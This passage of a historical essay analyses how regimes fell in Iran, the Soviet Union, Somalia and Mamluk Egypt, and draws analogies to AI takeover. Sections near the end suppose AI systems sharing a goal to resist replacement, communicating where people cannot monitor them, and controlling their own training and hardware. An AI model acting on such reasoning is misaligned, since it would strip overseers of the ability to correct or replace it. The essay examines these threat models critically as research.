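| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

In group A one person protests, but nobody else will join until two people are protesting, so nothing more happens. Group B is the same except that its second member will join a lone protester. The third then joins those two, and soon all ten are protesting. Group C is on average much readier to revolt than B, but nobody will join its one protester. A false rumour that two people were already protesting would bring out everyone in C.

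Kuran also gives people different weights, because a lieutenant in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote district, so a fairly small group can carry out a revolution if its members hold the right positions. He measures "revolutionary potential" as the rise in opposition support that a revolution would bring minus the rise in expected support needed to start it. If support could go from zero to 100% once people expected 20%, the potential would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If support would settle at 80% and people had to expect 50% first, the potential would be only 0.3.

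Nobody can observe these thresholds in advance, which explains why the revolution came as a surprise but also makes the theory hard to test. Kuran's evidence is mainly that people failed to foresee it. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates that the shah would manage to suppress the unrest. In December, with his permission to stay in France due to run out the following April, his aides were still trying to find him another place of exile.

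Kurzman agrees with Kuran that Iranians protested when they expected others to, but disagrees about what they had believed before. Kuran treats private views as fixed and assumes that many people had hidden theirs. Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, quotes Kurzman as saying that many people came to see the monarchy as illegitimate only once they thought the movement could win. If he is right, even an honest secret ballot in 1977 would not have revealed the danger to the shah. Both mechanisms probably operated, and in either case the shah's authority depended on people believing it would last.

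Officers face the same problem during a coup. For *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best move depends on what the others do, because joining the losing side is extremely dangerous. Singh found that success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to appear in control and bound to win. Causation could partly run the other way, since plotters who are already winning can more easily appear bound to win. Still, the finding helps explain why a few units can decide the fate of a large army, and why plotters who hold tanks and buildings can fail, as they did in Moscow in 1991. Plotters using AI might need to persuade far fewer officers.

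### How often defection decides the outcome

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to remove a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counted security-force defection only where orders broke down on a large scale, not routine desertion. Such defection occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without defection on that scale, so by this measure a campaign can succeed even if the state keeps its coercive monopoly.

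Defection does seem to help a great deal. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, it multiplied the odds of success against failure by 4.44. The multiplier was 46.51 for nonviolent campaigns alone, and 2.10 and statistically insignificant for violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth overstate the effect when they interpret the 46.51 figure as making success forty-six times more likely. If a campaign has a 20% chance of success and otherwise fails, its odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 46.51 gives about 11.6 to 1, or a 92% chance of success, which is a very large increase but less than fivefold.

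The study is weaker on what makes soldiers defect. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolence to win soldiers over, but nonviolent methods had no significant effect on defection in their test. Their data also don't show whether defections came before or after a campaign started succeeding. Soldiers may change sides because a campaign is about to win, as Kuran's model would suggest, and defection would then be partly a result of success. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge this limit, and also that the data probably leave out nonviolent movements that governments crushed early.

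Campaigns are also hard to sort into violent and nonviolent. Kurzman calls the Iranian revolution largely peaceful, but conscripts killed their officers and an armed insurrection preceded the generals' declaration. Chenoweth later argued, in a piece listed by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, that defection does not always bring transformation. Her example is Egypt in 2013, where the army removed an elected president after mass protests and kept power for itself.

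### The shah, Washington and the design of the army

According to Eisenstadt, people who knew the shah broadly agree that he was weak and indecisive. He sent troops into the streets with orders not to use lethal force except as a last resort, then joined the criticism when they killed people. He agreed to martial law but quickly offered compromises that undercut it. He also had cancer, first diagnosed in 1973. Some sources say medication left him listless, while others say the illness did not affect his judgement. His government had put down serious unrest in 1963, when he was younger and healthier.

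Kurzman doubts that a firmer ruler could have survived by force, because the army could not control everywhere at once, according to Danny Reviews' *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*. The government that replaced the shah provides some evidence that a firmer ruler could have survived. It set up the Revolutionary Guards in 1979 as a counterweight to the regular army, later built specialised forces for controlling unrest, and crushed another uprising in January 2026. Age of Revolutions (2026) attributes the uprising's failure at least partly to the limits of American and Israeli support for the demonstrators. The shah and his successors differed in resolve, the organisation of their forces and their foreign relations, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most.

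Foreign pressure looks like a weaker explanation for the shah's fall. By Jafari's account, President Jimmy Carter's human rights policy helped loosen repression in 1977. But the Carter administration restated its support for the shah after Black Friday, and as he prepared to leave, it sent General Robert Huyser to urge the commanders to back Bakhtiar and not to stage a coup. The shah still believed that Washington was conspiring with the opposition. Foreign powers had put him on the throne in 1941 and kept him there in 1953, so even a mistaken belief that they had abandoned him could have weakened his will to resist.

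The design of the army explains the generals' behaviour better. To protect himself from a coup, the shah made each service chief report to him separately, barred them from meeting to plan together and encouraged rivalries between them. No commander could move troops without his approval. The Association for Iranian Studies' *How the Shah's Imperial Army Failed to Protect the Pahlavi Dynasty* likewise describes an army that malfunctioned after he left. In Singh's terms, the measures that made it very hard for officers to coordinate against the shah also left them unable to coordinate to save his government.

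This doesn't explain the mutinies of December, when the shah was still in Tehran and able to give orders. Encyclopaedia Iranica points to low pay below the rank of colonel and to conscripts who did menial work for very little pay. The army had also prepared since 1963 mainly for foreign wars. Its tanks and fighter aircraft were of little use against marchers, and its soldiers had no proper training in crowd control. The shah's indecision left these men facing demonstrators for most of a year, long enough for both sides to learn how unpopular he was.

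### Whose refusal mattered

Most soldiers never mutinied, but enough conscripts and warrant officers did that commanders doubted the rest and kept whole units in barracks. In February the generals refused to choose between two governments, which in practice gave the country to Khomeini. Automated weapons could eliminate disobedience by conscripts, since machines don't desert and have no relatives in the crowd. Warrant officers and generals might still be able to disobey, because people would still have to maintain the machines and decide whose orders they should follow.

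The strikers cut off the shah's revenue, and soldiers could force them back to work only for a time. Later in the winter, Time's *One Man's Word Is Law* reported that oil workers loyal to Khomeini had ordered the army out of the fields and won pay rises of 22½%. The oil industry already needed few workers for each barrel it produced, but this did not protect the shah because those workers were hard to replace. Automation could similarly leave a smaller group of workers with the power to refuse, and would end that power only if rulers could do without that group too.

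Officials and managers also stopped obeying, though there is less evidence about them. State employees went on strike, the head of the national oil company left the country and the head of the regency council changed sides. Software might do some of the clerks' work during a strike, but it could not have settled whether Bakhtiar or Bazargan was prime minister. Until people agreed on that, even officials who were willing to obey would not have known whose orders to follow.

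## The Soviet Union and Somalia, 1991: state collapse with and without a successor

Central authority stopped functioning in both the Soviet Union and Somalia in 1991, but only the Soviet Union had successors ready to take over. That autumn, Soviet officials had two presidents, Mikhail Gorbachev of the Soviet Union and Boris Yeltsin of Russia, its largest republic. Many of the officials in Moscow ended up working for Yeltsin, often at the same desks. In Somalia, President Mohamed Siad Barre had fled the capital in January, and looters soon stripped the ministries.

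Not all definitions of state collapse cover both cases. William Zartman, in *Collapsed States* (1995), applied the term when a state's structure, legitimate authority, law and political order have fallen apart and people have to rebuild them in some form, old or new. Robert Rotberg, in *When States Fail* (2004), graded states by how well they supply "political goods", above all security. His lowest grade is the collapsed state, a rare and extreme kind of failed state with a vacuum of authority, where people get security from whoever is strongest nearby. Somalia was his main example. The Soviet Union fits Zartman's definition, because fifteen states had to replace its central institutions, but it hardly fits Rotberg's, because police, schools and pensions carried on in most republics.

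Zartman also listed warning signs. The gravest comes when a government loses control of its own agents and they start working for themselves.

### A bank run among officials

In *Stealing the State*, the American political scientist Steven Solnick argues that the Soviet state collapsed mainly because officials seized the assets they were supposed to manage, not because of deadlock among the leaders or a revolution from below. He studied the Communist youth league, the system that assigned graduates to jobs, and military conscription.

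Solnick (1996), in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, analyzes the Soviet state in terms of principals and agents. The state legally owned almost everything, but local officials controlled the property and money in practice. Their superiors could not easily check on them, because the officials themselves supplied most of the information. The officials obeyed because they believed Moscow would punish anyone it caught disobeying.

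Reforms that gave local officials more freedom made them even harder to monitor. Some took a building or a bank account for themselves, and their colleagues realised that Moscow was not punishing them and that the organisation might not last. Anyone who stayed honest to the end would be left with nothing, which Solnick, using a term from game theory, calls the "sucker's payoff". So officials hurried to take what they could before others did, which left less of the organisation to stay loyal to.

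Banks can fail in the same way. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so it can pay the usual withdrawals but not everyone at once. Savers have no reason to withdraw their money if they expect others to leave theirs in, but a queue gives them one, even if the bank was sound before the queue formed. The comparison is imperfect, because savers withdraw money that belongs to them, whereas the officials were stealing. Moscow might therefore have stopped the run by punishing the first few officials who stole, which is why its reputation for punishing matters so much in Solnick's model.

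His account of the youth league, the Komsomol, follows these steps closely. Before the reforms, the centre set targets for membership, and by 1984 over half of all new members were fourteen, the minimum age. The totals looked healthy, but Moscow could learn little from them about what the branches were doing. In his report *The Komsomol Diagnosis*, Mironenko (1987), then the league's leader, admitted that the league had twice doubled its membership since the 1940s while losing its grip on young people.

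Mironenko had dropped the membership targets in August 1986. The following year new financial rules gave branches control of their own budgets, first in 56 large branches and then, over two years, throughout the league. By 1989 each level's finances were almost completely separate from those of the levels above and below. The league went into business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Communist Youth League, Once a Haven for 42 Million* (1991), it ran trading firms and video salons that showed soft pornography, with the tax breaks of a youth group. To protect its own share, the central leadership put money into banks and companies, and in March 1991 Mironenko told Solnick that any republic's Komsomol that seceded would get none of it. By then the Lithuanian and Estonian organisations had closed or broken away.

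In September 1991 the Komsomol, the Soviet Communist youth league, met for the last time, to divide its property among about 23 successor groups. Membership had fallen from 42 million in 1985 to fewer than 20 million, but the league still had more than 100,000 full-time employees, a publishing house and a chain of youth hotels. One delegate told the Los Angeles Times that a battle was going on in the corridors. Some reporters from the league's own newspapers suspected that the leaders were dissolving it to get hold of its assets.

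The Communist Party collapsed with less obvious theft. Ōgushi (2005) traced the collapse through the party's archives in *The Disintegration of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*. Gorbachev cut back the party departments that managed the economy before government bodies were ready to take over. Members left because the party no longer had a clear purpose, so it lost the dues that had paid for most of its budget. It went into business to raise money and to keep elected councils from nationalising its property, but doing so scattered the property among separate ventures. When Yeltsin suspended the party in August 1991, it did not resist.

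China is Solnick's main comparison. Its leaders gave local officials more economic freedom than Gorbachev did, but they could still monitor those officials and kept a reputation for disciplining them. Before a party meeting in November 1993, for example, they rotated or retired many provincial leaders, including the party secretary of Jiangsu, the richest province. New forms of shared ownership also let officials profit from running a business, so they had less reason to strip its assets. The Soviet state probably would have survived delegation too if Moscow had still been able to monitor and punish its officials.

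### The coup of August 1991

In August 1991, men who already ran most of the Soviet state tried to save it by force. Gorbachev had negotiated a treaty that would have moved many of Moscow's powers to the republics, and the signing was to begin on 20 August. On the 18th a delegation visited him at his holiday home in Crimea, where the telephones had just gone dead, and asked him to support an emergency committee or hand his authority to the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev. He refused. The committee's eight members included Yanaev, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB. On the morning of the 19th they announced that Gorbachev was ill and that Yanaev had taken over, and they sent troops into Moscow.

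Kapp had lacked the support of officials, while these plotters headed the ministries and, on paper, commanded almost every armed unit in the country. But the KGB failed to arrest Yeltsin, whom Russian voters had elected president in June. By about ten o'clock he was in the Russian parliament building calling for resistance, and thousands of people came to protect him. A few tank crews changed sides that day.

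The committee ordered an assault on the building only in the early hours of 21 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB commando unit meant to lead it, were unwilling to attack, and the commanders of the paratroops and the air force were already working against the plan. After a clash that killed three civilians, the troops stopped. That afternoon several of the plotters flew to Crimea to see Gorbachev, and a Russian delegation arrested them there.

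Ōgushi attributes the coup's failure more to the plotters' weakness than to Yeltsin's strength. When a visitor asked whether the plotters had a plan, the defence minister said no and the head of the KGB said yes. The troops belonged to the army, the KGB and the interior ministry. In Ōgushi's view, only the Communist Party had been able to hold these forces together, but by 1991 it no longer could. A few regional party committees backed the coup, but most waited to see who would win.

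Yeltsin had the Russian parliament behind him as well as a crowd. In June 1990 the parliament had declared sovereignty and claimed the Union's property and institutions on Russian territory. *Perestroika's Demise* (2015) calls this kind of takeover a "revolution from above", because the opposition seizes power through an institution that is already part of the state. After the coup, Yeltsin's government took over one Union ministry after another, and by the end of November it was paying the Union's wage bill. Ukraine declared independence and claimed the Soviet forces on its soil. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union dissolved, and Gorbachev resigned on the 25th. Neither he nor the plotters could regain their authority, so the Soviet case was a displacement as well as a collapse.

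### Nationalism, economic decline and Gorbachev

Solnick's model explains why officials deserted Moscow, but not why so much of what they left behind went to the republics. In *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, Beissinger (2009) argues that nationalism did much to determine how communism collapsed, and objects that many accounts, including Solnick's, treat nationalism merely as something that followed. In his earlier book, reviewed in Governance Across Borders' *Bordercrossing Books* (2013), he counts 6,663 protest demonstrations from 1987 to 1992, compared with 185 from 1965 to 1986, which is more than a hundred times as many per year. The counts come largely from press reports, so a freer press probably explains part of the increase, but hardly all of it.

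Nationalist movements arose in the Baltic republics in 1988 and spread through the Caucasus, Moldova and Ukraine to Russia, each learning from earlier ones. Even conscription, one of Solnick's cases, broke down most severely where national movements were strong and republican governments protected young men who ignored their call-up. If nationalism had been absent, officials might have stolen from the Soviet state without breaking it up.

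Economic decline is a weaker explanation for the Soviet collapse than it looks. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, notes that Soviet output per head rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987. Growth slowed badly after the mid-1970s, but output was still rising in 1989. Then real incomes fell by a third in four years. Many poor and stagnant economies survive, so he looks for what could have turned slow growth into sudden collapse.

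Harrison models the command economy as a game between a dictator and a producer. The dictator pays for rewards and monitoring, keeps whatever output is left, and has to pay extra if he punishes a strike. In an invented example, output is worth 10 a year, rewards cost 6 and monitoring costs 3, so the dictator keeps 1. He values all his future surpluses together at 20, but crushing a strike would cost him 30, so he would do better to let the system end. It can last for years if workers believe he would crush any strike, but it ends when they strike and he doesn't.

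In his account, the test came with the strike wave of summer 1989, which the government met with concessions. Output began to fall the following year. The timing fits his model, but much else changed in 1989, and a model built to explain a single collapse is hard to refute. The model complements Solnick's account well, since workers and officials both discovered that Moscow would not punish them.

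The government also ran out of money in these years. *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, Guriev's review of a book by the historian Chris Miller, puts the budget deficit at 2% of GDP in 1985, 10% in 1990 and over 30% in 1991, though scholars dispute the figures. By Miller's account, Gorbachev understood the reforms of Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, and tried to copy several of them, but the farm and industrial lobbies blocked him. He kept subsidising them, held consumer prices down to avoid unrest, and paid for both by borrowing and printing money. Accurate information was scarce even at the top. When Gorbachev asked to see the budget in 1982, Yuri Andropov, then head of the party, told him it was off limits.

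Gorbachev also avoided the large-scale force that Deng used against protesters in June 1989, although Soviet troops did kill civilians in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius. The economist Vladimir Kontorovich thought the Soviet system might have survived if Andropov had lived longer or Gorbachev had been less sure of himself. Harrison replies that this doesn't explain why a few decisions did so much damage or why nobody reversed them. Solnick's model helps explain why the decisions weren't reversed, since an official who had already taken a building was unlikely to give it back. Gorbachev's choices probably do explain why the crisis came when it did.

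### Somalia after Siad Barre

Siad Barre, a general, took power in a coup in 1969. After losing a war against Ethiopia in 1977 and 1978, he depended heavily on foreign aid and on officers from his own and allied clans. Somali clans are large groups that trace their descent through the male line and divide into many smaller branches. As rebellions spread, he armed some clans against others. When northern rebels attacked the city of Hargeisa in 1988, his air force and artillery destroyed much of it. Western donors then cut their aid. By 1990 the army had broken up largely along clan lines, and the government controlled little beyond the capital, Mogadishu. Siad Barre fled the city on the night of 26 January 1991.

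The United Somali Congress, the rebel group that drove out Siad Barre, could not agree on his successor. Within days one wing proclaimed Ali Mahdi Mohamed, a hotel owner, president. Mohamed Farah Aidid, the group's main military commander, rejected him. From November their militias shelled each other across Mogadishu for about four months. Fighting and looting in the farming districts to the south helped cause a famine that killed more than 200,000 people.

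The run on the army resembled the one Solnick described, but the penalty for being last was much worse. A Komsomol official who waited too long lost a share of some property, whereas a clan that disarmed before its neighbours risked being massacred, so no militia had good reason to go first. American and United Nations troops arrived in 1992 to protect food deliveries, and the last of them left in 1995 without having restored a government.

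Ken Menkhaus, a political scientist, argued in *State Collapse in Somalia* (2003) that people were confusing three separate problems: the absence of a central government, armed conflict and lawlessness. Somalia remained without a central government through the 1990s, while conflict and lawlessness eased in many places. In *Governance without Government in Somalia* (2006) he described how people coped. Clan elders applied customary law and negotiated compensation for killings, local Islamic courts tried criminals, and traders hired guards. In 1999 leading businessmen in Mogadishu stopped paying the militia leaders, hired many of their gunmen and placed them under the courts. Telephone and money-transfer companies grew without any ministry to license them, and people kept using the old banknotes after the central bank closed.

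Menkhaus did not think this order was a good substitute for a state, because it was fragile and protected members of weak clans badly. But it changed what people wanted. Some businessmen and militia leaders profited from statelessness and sabotaged attempts to end it. Other people would have gained from a government, but they remembered the last one as a way for some clans to rob others and preferred the risks they knew. Transitional governments formed in 2000 and 2004 controlled very little. An alliance of Islamic courts took over most of the south in 2006, until Ethiopian troops drove it out that December. Somalia has had an internationally recognised federal government since 2012, but it has relied on foreign soldiers and money and has never controlled the whole country.

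The north-west did better. It declared independence as Somaliland in May 1991 and built a working government, although no member of the United Nations recognised it for more than thirty years.

### What the successors had

By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had all six breakdowns, if the Communist Party counts as the fallback that Gorbachev had lost. Somalia had at least five, though unchecked delegation is harder to find there because Siad Barre ruled so personally. The results were very different despite the similar breakdowns, so the breakdowns can help explain why a ruler fell but not whether anyone would replace him, which depended on what was left for a successor to use.

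| | Russia, late 1991 | Mogadishu, 1991 | Somaliland, mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Union ministries with their staff | Militias; looted offices | A small new administration |
| Revenue | Taxes, oil exports, control of the money supply | Checkpoints, looting, stolen food aid | Customs duties from the port of Berbera |
| Armed force | Units mostly intact under their officers | Divided among rival militias | Some militias absorbed after clan agreements |
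| Claim to rule | A president elected with 57% of the vote | Two rivals, neither widely accepted | A president chosen by clan elders in 1993 |

Somaliland matters most here because it began with almost as little as Mogadishu. Its clan elders had enough standing to broker a settlement, and businessmen lent money to the new government. The process took several years and many conferences, and fighting broke out again between 1994 and 1996. A successor can therefore build an administration after a collapse, but it needs people whom others already obey.

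An AI system that brought down a government by disrupting its banks and power supply, but had no administration of its own, would be in a worse position than Aidid, who at least had a clan and several thousand armed men. It would have to persuade people to collect taxes for it and carry out its orders, while competing with mayors, army officers and anyone else people already obeyed. The human organisations least damaged by the disruption would be the most likely to benefit, though the country could still suffer terribly for decades.

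The situation would be different if AI systems were already doing most of the ministries' work when the government fell. They would resemble the Soviet officials of 1991, whose work any new government needed. Yeltsin could take over those officials because they accepted his orders and he could pay them. A government inheriting AI systems would also need to know that they would accept its orders, and it would have few clerks to replace them if they did not.

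## Egypt, 1250: trained slave-soldiers replace their masters

In 1250 a new sultan of Egypt inherited his father's commanders, many of them former slaves whom his father had bought and trained as soldiers. He threatened to get rid of them, and they killed him less than three months after he joined the army. By the end of 1260 former slaves ruled Egypt and most of Syria, and they kept power until the Ottomans defeated them in 1517.

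These soldiers were Mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "owned". Their masters had designed almost every part of their upbringing to prevent a revolt.

### A system built for loyalty

The Abbasid caliphs of Baghdad began to rely heavily on slave-soldiers in the ninth century. Petry explains in *The Mamluk Sultanate* that the Arab conquerors' descendants had by then settled among the people they ruled, so the caliphs could no longer count on them as a separate force. A slave from abroad had no tribe or family in the country to compete for his loyalty.

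According to Waterson's *Who Were the Mamluks?* (2018), slave traders supplied boys of about 13. In the thirteenth century most were Kipchak Turks from the steppes. They came young so that the master who fed and promoted them could take the place of the family they had lost. They converted to Islam, the religion of the state they would defend, and spent years in barracks learning to ride and shoot. The barracks also kept them away from the townspeople and their quarrels. The master then freed them, so they owed him their freedom as well as their careers. The historian Ibn Khaldun, whom Petry quotes, thought buyers deliberately paid more than a boy was worth in order to strengthen his loyalty.

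A successful Mamluk received the revenue from a piece of land. These grants were temporary and revocable, so a disloyal commander could lose his income (Blaydes 2018, *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*). His sons could not in principle inherit the grant or join the regiments, because they were born free and Muslim, and Islamic law forbade enslaving them. No Mamluk family was supposed to build up power over several generations. The rule may have been loosely applied from the start, since one fourteenth-century chronicler says that a dead Mamluk's grant went to his son, or to a comrade if he had none.

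Rulers valued slave-soldiers because having them meant depending less on other people. Blaydes and Chaney (2011), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, argue that sultans with imported armies had less reason to bargain with local notables, the kind of people who blocked Louis XVI's taxes. But the sultans then depended on the Mamluks. Petry adds that isolation and constant competition led the Mamluks to look down on civilians, fear them, and expect a large share of the state's money in return for protection. Their isolation kept them from siding with other groups, but it also gave them common interests.

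### Al-Salih's commanders

Saladin's family, the Ayyubids, had ruled Egypt since 1171 and often fought each other for it. When al-Salih Ayyub became sultan in 1240, he already had reason to doubt his Mamluks. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (Lev, 2023) recounts that most of them had deserted him shortly before, when he lost Damascus to a relative. He gained the throne through a plot against his brother, and the plotters included Mamluks who had belonged to another Ayyubid, by then dead. He soon arrested several of the plotters and gave their regiment's land to his own men. By 1241, most of his commanders came from his own Mamluks.

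Al-Salih kept buying slave-soldiers, perhaps a thousand in all, and housed some of them beside the Nile. This regiment became known as the Bahriyya, or "men of the river". Lev thinks al-Salih persisted despite the desertions because he needed men to fill the senior commands.

### November 1249 to May 1250

Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army in June 1249 and took the port of Damietta. Al-Salih, already very ill, died in his camp at al-Mansura that November. His widow Shajar al-Durr, a former slave herself, hid his death with the help of a senior eunuch and the army's commander, Fakhr al-Din, and the three of them issued orders in his name.

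*Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024) describes how this looked from Cairo. Husam al-Din, the sultan's deputy there, received a forged letter telling him to swear a new oath, which named al-Salih's son Turanshah as heir and Fakhr al-Din as administrator of the realm. Other decrees reversed decisions the sultan had made. Husam al-Din and his friend, the historian Ibn Wasil, eventually worked out that a servant had written the signature on one of these decrees. Husam al-Din carried on with his work but secretly sent for Turanshah because he feared Fakhr al-Din would take the throne.

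Turanshah had been living in what is now south-eastern Turkey. Cairo proclaimed him sultan in January 1250, the crusaders killed Fakhr al-Din in February, and in April the Egyptians destroyed the crusading army and captured Louis. Ibn Wasil gave al-Salih's Mamluks much of the credit for these victories. Lev is sceptical, because nobody else confirms Ibn Wasil's account of their part at al-Mansura and the Mamluks were probably too few to decide a battle.

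The new sultan gave the best posts to followers he had brought with him. He broke a promise to grant Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya, and wrote threatening letters to Shajar al-Durr demanding money and jewels. He also dismissed Husam al-Din, who had done more than anyone to secure him the throne. By one account, he would get drunk, slice the tops off candles with his sword, and shout that he would do the same to the Bahriyya. He was about to release Louis under a peace agreement, which would have left him free to carry out a purge. The men he had threatened were together in one camp, far from Cairo, and had only days to act.

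On 2 May 1250 (3 May according to Lev), a Mamluk named Baybars wounded Sultan Turanshah with a sword after a banquet. Turanshah openly accused the Bahriyya regiment, which left them little choice but to kill him. He fled to a wooden tower, where he called for help from the guard regiments and Husam al-Din and offered to give up the throne and go home. Nobody came, and the Mamluks killed him beside the Nile.

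The chroniclers disagree about why nobody came to the sultan's aid. Ibn Wasil says the free-born commanders rode to help but turned back when messengers told them he was already dead. Ibn al-Khazraji describes 23 conspirators, some from al-Salih's wider circle, and says that sergeants of the guard calmed soldiers who wanted to fight by telling them it was for the best. El-Merheb suspects a joint coup, partly because the two groups agreed so quickly on how to share power. Ibn Wasil also had reason to protect his friend's reputation. If El-Merheb is right, the Mamluks overthrew their masters with the consent of some of the old elite.

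### Ruling in other people's names

The conspirators made Shajar al-Durr sultan, on the grounds that she was the widow of their master, al-Salih, and had helped run his realm. They offered command of the army to several people, including Husam al-Din, who declined. Aybak, one of al-Salih's Mamluks, eventually accepted. Within about three months she had to marry Aybak, and he took a royal title. An Ayyubid boy of about six then became the nominal ruler beside him, and for a time both names appeared on official documents. Aybak later imprisoned the boy.

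The Mamluks held military power in May 1250, but they evidently doubted that people would accept orders from a former slave. They therefore ruled through the dead sultan's family until they had won enough battles to rule in their own name. Kapp faced the same doubt about his authority in Berlin in 1920, but he simply announced that he was chancellor.

Five of the six breakdowns appeared, two of them only in part:

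| When | Breakdown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| From 1240 | Elite dependence | Al-Salih filled most senior commands with his own Mamluks |
| November 1249 | Command crisis | The sultan died, and his heir was hundreds of miles away |
| Winter of 1249–50 | Unchecked delegation (partial) | Officials carried out decrees forged in a dead man's name |
| April 1250 | Loss of fallback (partial) | Turanshah dismissed loyal free-born commanders before he had troops to replace the Mamluks |
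| 2 May 1250 | Loss of coercive monopoly | The guard regiments stood by while the Mamluks killed him |

There was no fiscal breakdown. The war had drained the treasury, but Turanshah still handed out more than 300,000 dinars in Damascus on his way to Egypt. Rulers can therefore be displaced while they still have money. Al-Salih also depended on this military elite for about ten years without losing power. That dependence became fatal when command passed to his heir, Turanshah, who threatened the commanders before he could manage without them.

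Other Ayyubids still had armies, so the family still had a fallback. The ruler of Aleppo and Damascus invaded Egypt in early 1251 and routed one wing of Aybak's army. He lost because some of his own Mamluks changed sides during the battle.

### Buying their own successors

Under the Ayyubids, free-born princes decided which boys to buy, who would train them and whom to promote. After 1250, former slaves made these decisions. New recruits now owed their careers to a Mamluk master rather than to the old dynasty. Waterson notes that Baybars, who became sultan in 1260, helped to keep slaves coming from the Black Sea by maintaining friendly relations with the Golden Horde, the Mongol state in what is now southern Russia.

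This arrangement kept the Mamluks in power as a group for 267 years, although individual sultans lasted only about seven years on average and few died naturally. When a sultan fell, his successor was nearly always another Mamluk or someone the Mamluks had chosen. Victories over the Mongols and the crusaders also helped by giving the new rulers a claim to be the defenders of Islam.

Peter Turchin, who worked on the stress indicator with Goldstone, has suggested another reason. In his account, the Mamluks avoided the surplus of ambitious heirs that troubled other states because they set the size of their elite by how many boys they bought, and their own sons could not join it. But the record of murdered sultans shows that plenty of men still competed for the throne. Sons also inherited it, and the family of Sultan Qalawun, a former slave, supplied most of the sultans between 1279 and 1382.

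Commanders were responsible for enforcing the ban on inheritance, but they also gained the most from getting around it. They provided for their children by turning land into religious endowments, which could support a family for generations. Blaydes finds that land moved out of the revocable grants over time.

### The analogy with AI

An essay published online in 2025 presents the coup as a precedent for AI takeover. It treats Mamluk training as an early attempt at alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. In its account, the slave-soldiers obeyed perfectly at first, gradually accumulated power, and struck during a wartime succession crisis. They then took over the process that produced them, which the essay compares to AI systems copying and adapting themselves without human help. It concludes that initial alignment does not guarantee lasting alignment.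 It adds that the Mamluks did not need superhuman intelligence, since they only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and stay coordinated in a crisis. Much of the essay is written as a joke, and a footnote mocks readers who take the comparison too literally.

Trained slave-soldiers did replace their Ayyubid masters, but they had not been perfectly obedient before then. Al-Salih's Mamluks had deserted him before he reached Cairo, and in 1227 his father had arrested ten commanders of an earlier Mamluk corps because he suspected them of favouring his brother. The Ayyubids don't seem to have been fooled by good behaviour during training. They kept using soldiers they had reason to distrust because they distrusted their relatives and free-born troops even more. A government or company might likewise keep using an unreliable AI system if it thought the alternatives were worse.

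The Mamluks were also much less united than the essay implies. Lev describes the groups of the 1250s as small, fragmented bands of "rootless desperados". In January 1254 Aybak had Aqtay murdered, and most of the Bahriyya fled to Syria. There they served Ayyubid princes, and in 1257 and 1258 they joined one in attacking Egypt. Baybars became sultan by killing another Mamluk sultan, Qutuz. These divisions gave the Ayyubids a real chance to regain power, which they failed to take.

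The Mamluks needed the people they ruled. Fuess notes in *The Urgent Need for Cash* that farming provided most of the state's revenue, and soldiers who had grown up in barracks could not replace the peasants or the clerks who assessed their taxes. One deputy minister under Aybak was valuable mainly because he was loyal and could speak Turkish with the commanders. Aybak used terror to collect new taxes, but the Mamluks had good reason to keep the population alive and working. The essay's observation that Cairo flourished under the Mamluks is therefore weak evidence about life under AI systems, which might not need human workers at all.

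Slave-soldiers often served for generations without taking the throne. The Ayyubids had used them since Saladin's time, and the plotters of 1240 only replaced one Ayyubid with another. Turkish soldiers killed several Abbasid caliphs in the 860s but chose each successor from the same family, and later caliphs recovered some of their power. The Ottoman janissaries, infantry whom the sultans originally recruited as slaves, deposed several sultans but never replaced the dynasty. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed them in 1826 after securing the loyalty of his artillery, a preparation Turanshah had not made.

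These cases show that slave-soldiers rarely seized the throne, but they could displace a ruler without doing so. Petry says that few regimes managed to confine slave-soldiers to military work, and that some rulers became figureheads for their own slaves. A figurehead who cannot regain the power to make decisions has been displaced, even if his family keeps the throne.

### What AI systems would need

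AI systems could repeat what the Mamluks did only if enough of them shared a purpose, though it could be narrow and short-lived. The conspirators of 1250 agreed on little except that Turanshah must not purge them. AI systems with quite different goals might likewise all have a reason to resist replacement. Copies of a single model could agree more easily than the Mamluks did because their training would be identical. But a developer who found a dangerous goal in one copy would also know to look for it in the others.

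AI systems would also have to coordinate. The Mamluks lived in the same camp, had known each other for years and could talk without the sultan hearing. AI systems would need a way to communicate that people did not monitor or could not understand. Each would also have to expect the others to act, the problem Kuran's demonstrators and Singh's officers faced. (The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, covered below, offers some evidence on agents acting together.) Unless AI systems controlled weapons themselves, they would also need armed people to stand aside, as the guard regiments did.

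To stay in power, AI systems would need control over their own reproduction. Full control would mean that they chose which models to train and with what goals, and could secure the chips and power to run them, while people could no longer intervene. A system that copies its files onto another computer does not have this control, because someone else may still own the computer, pay for the electricity and decide what the next model learns. Even the Mamluks never had full control. They relied on Genoese and Venetian ships to carry recruits and on Mongol rulers to let them leave, though those suppliers had no particular reason to want the Ayyubids back.

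## Imperial China: rulers who approved what others had drafted

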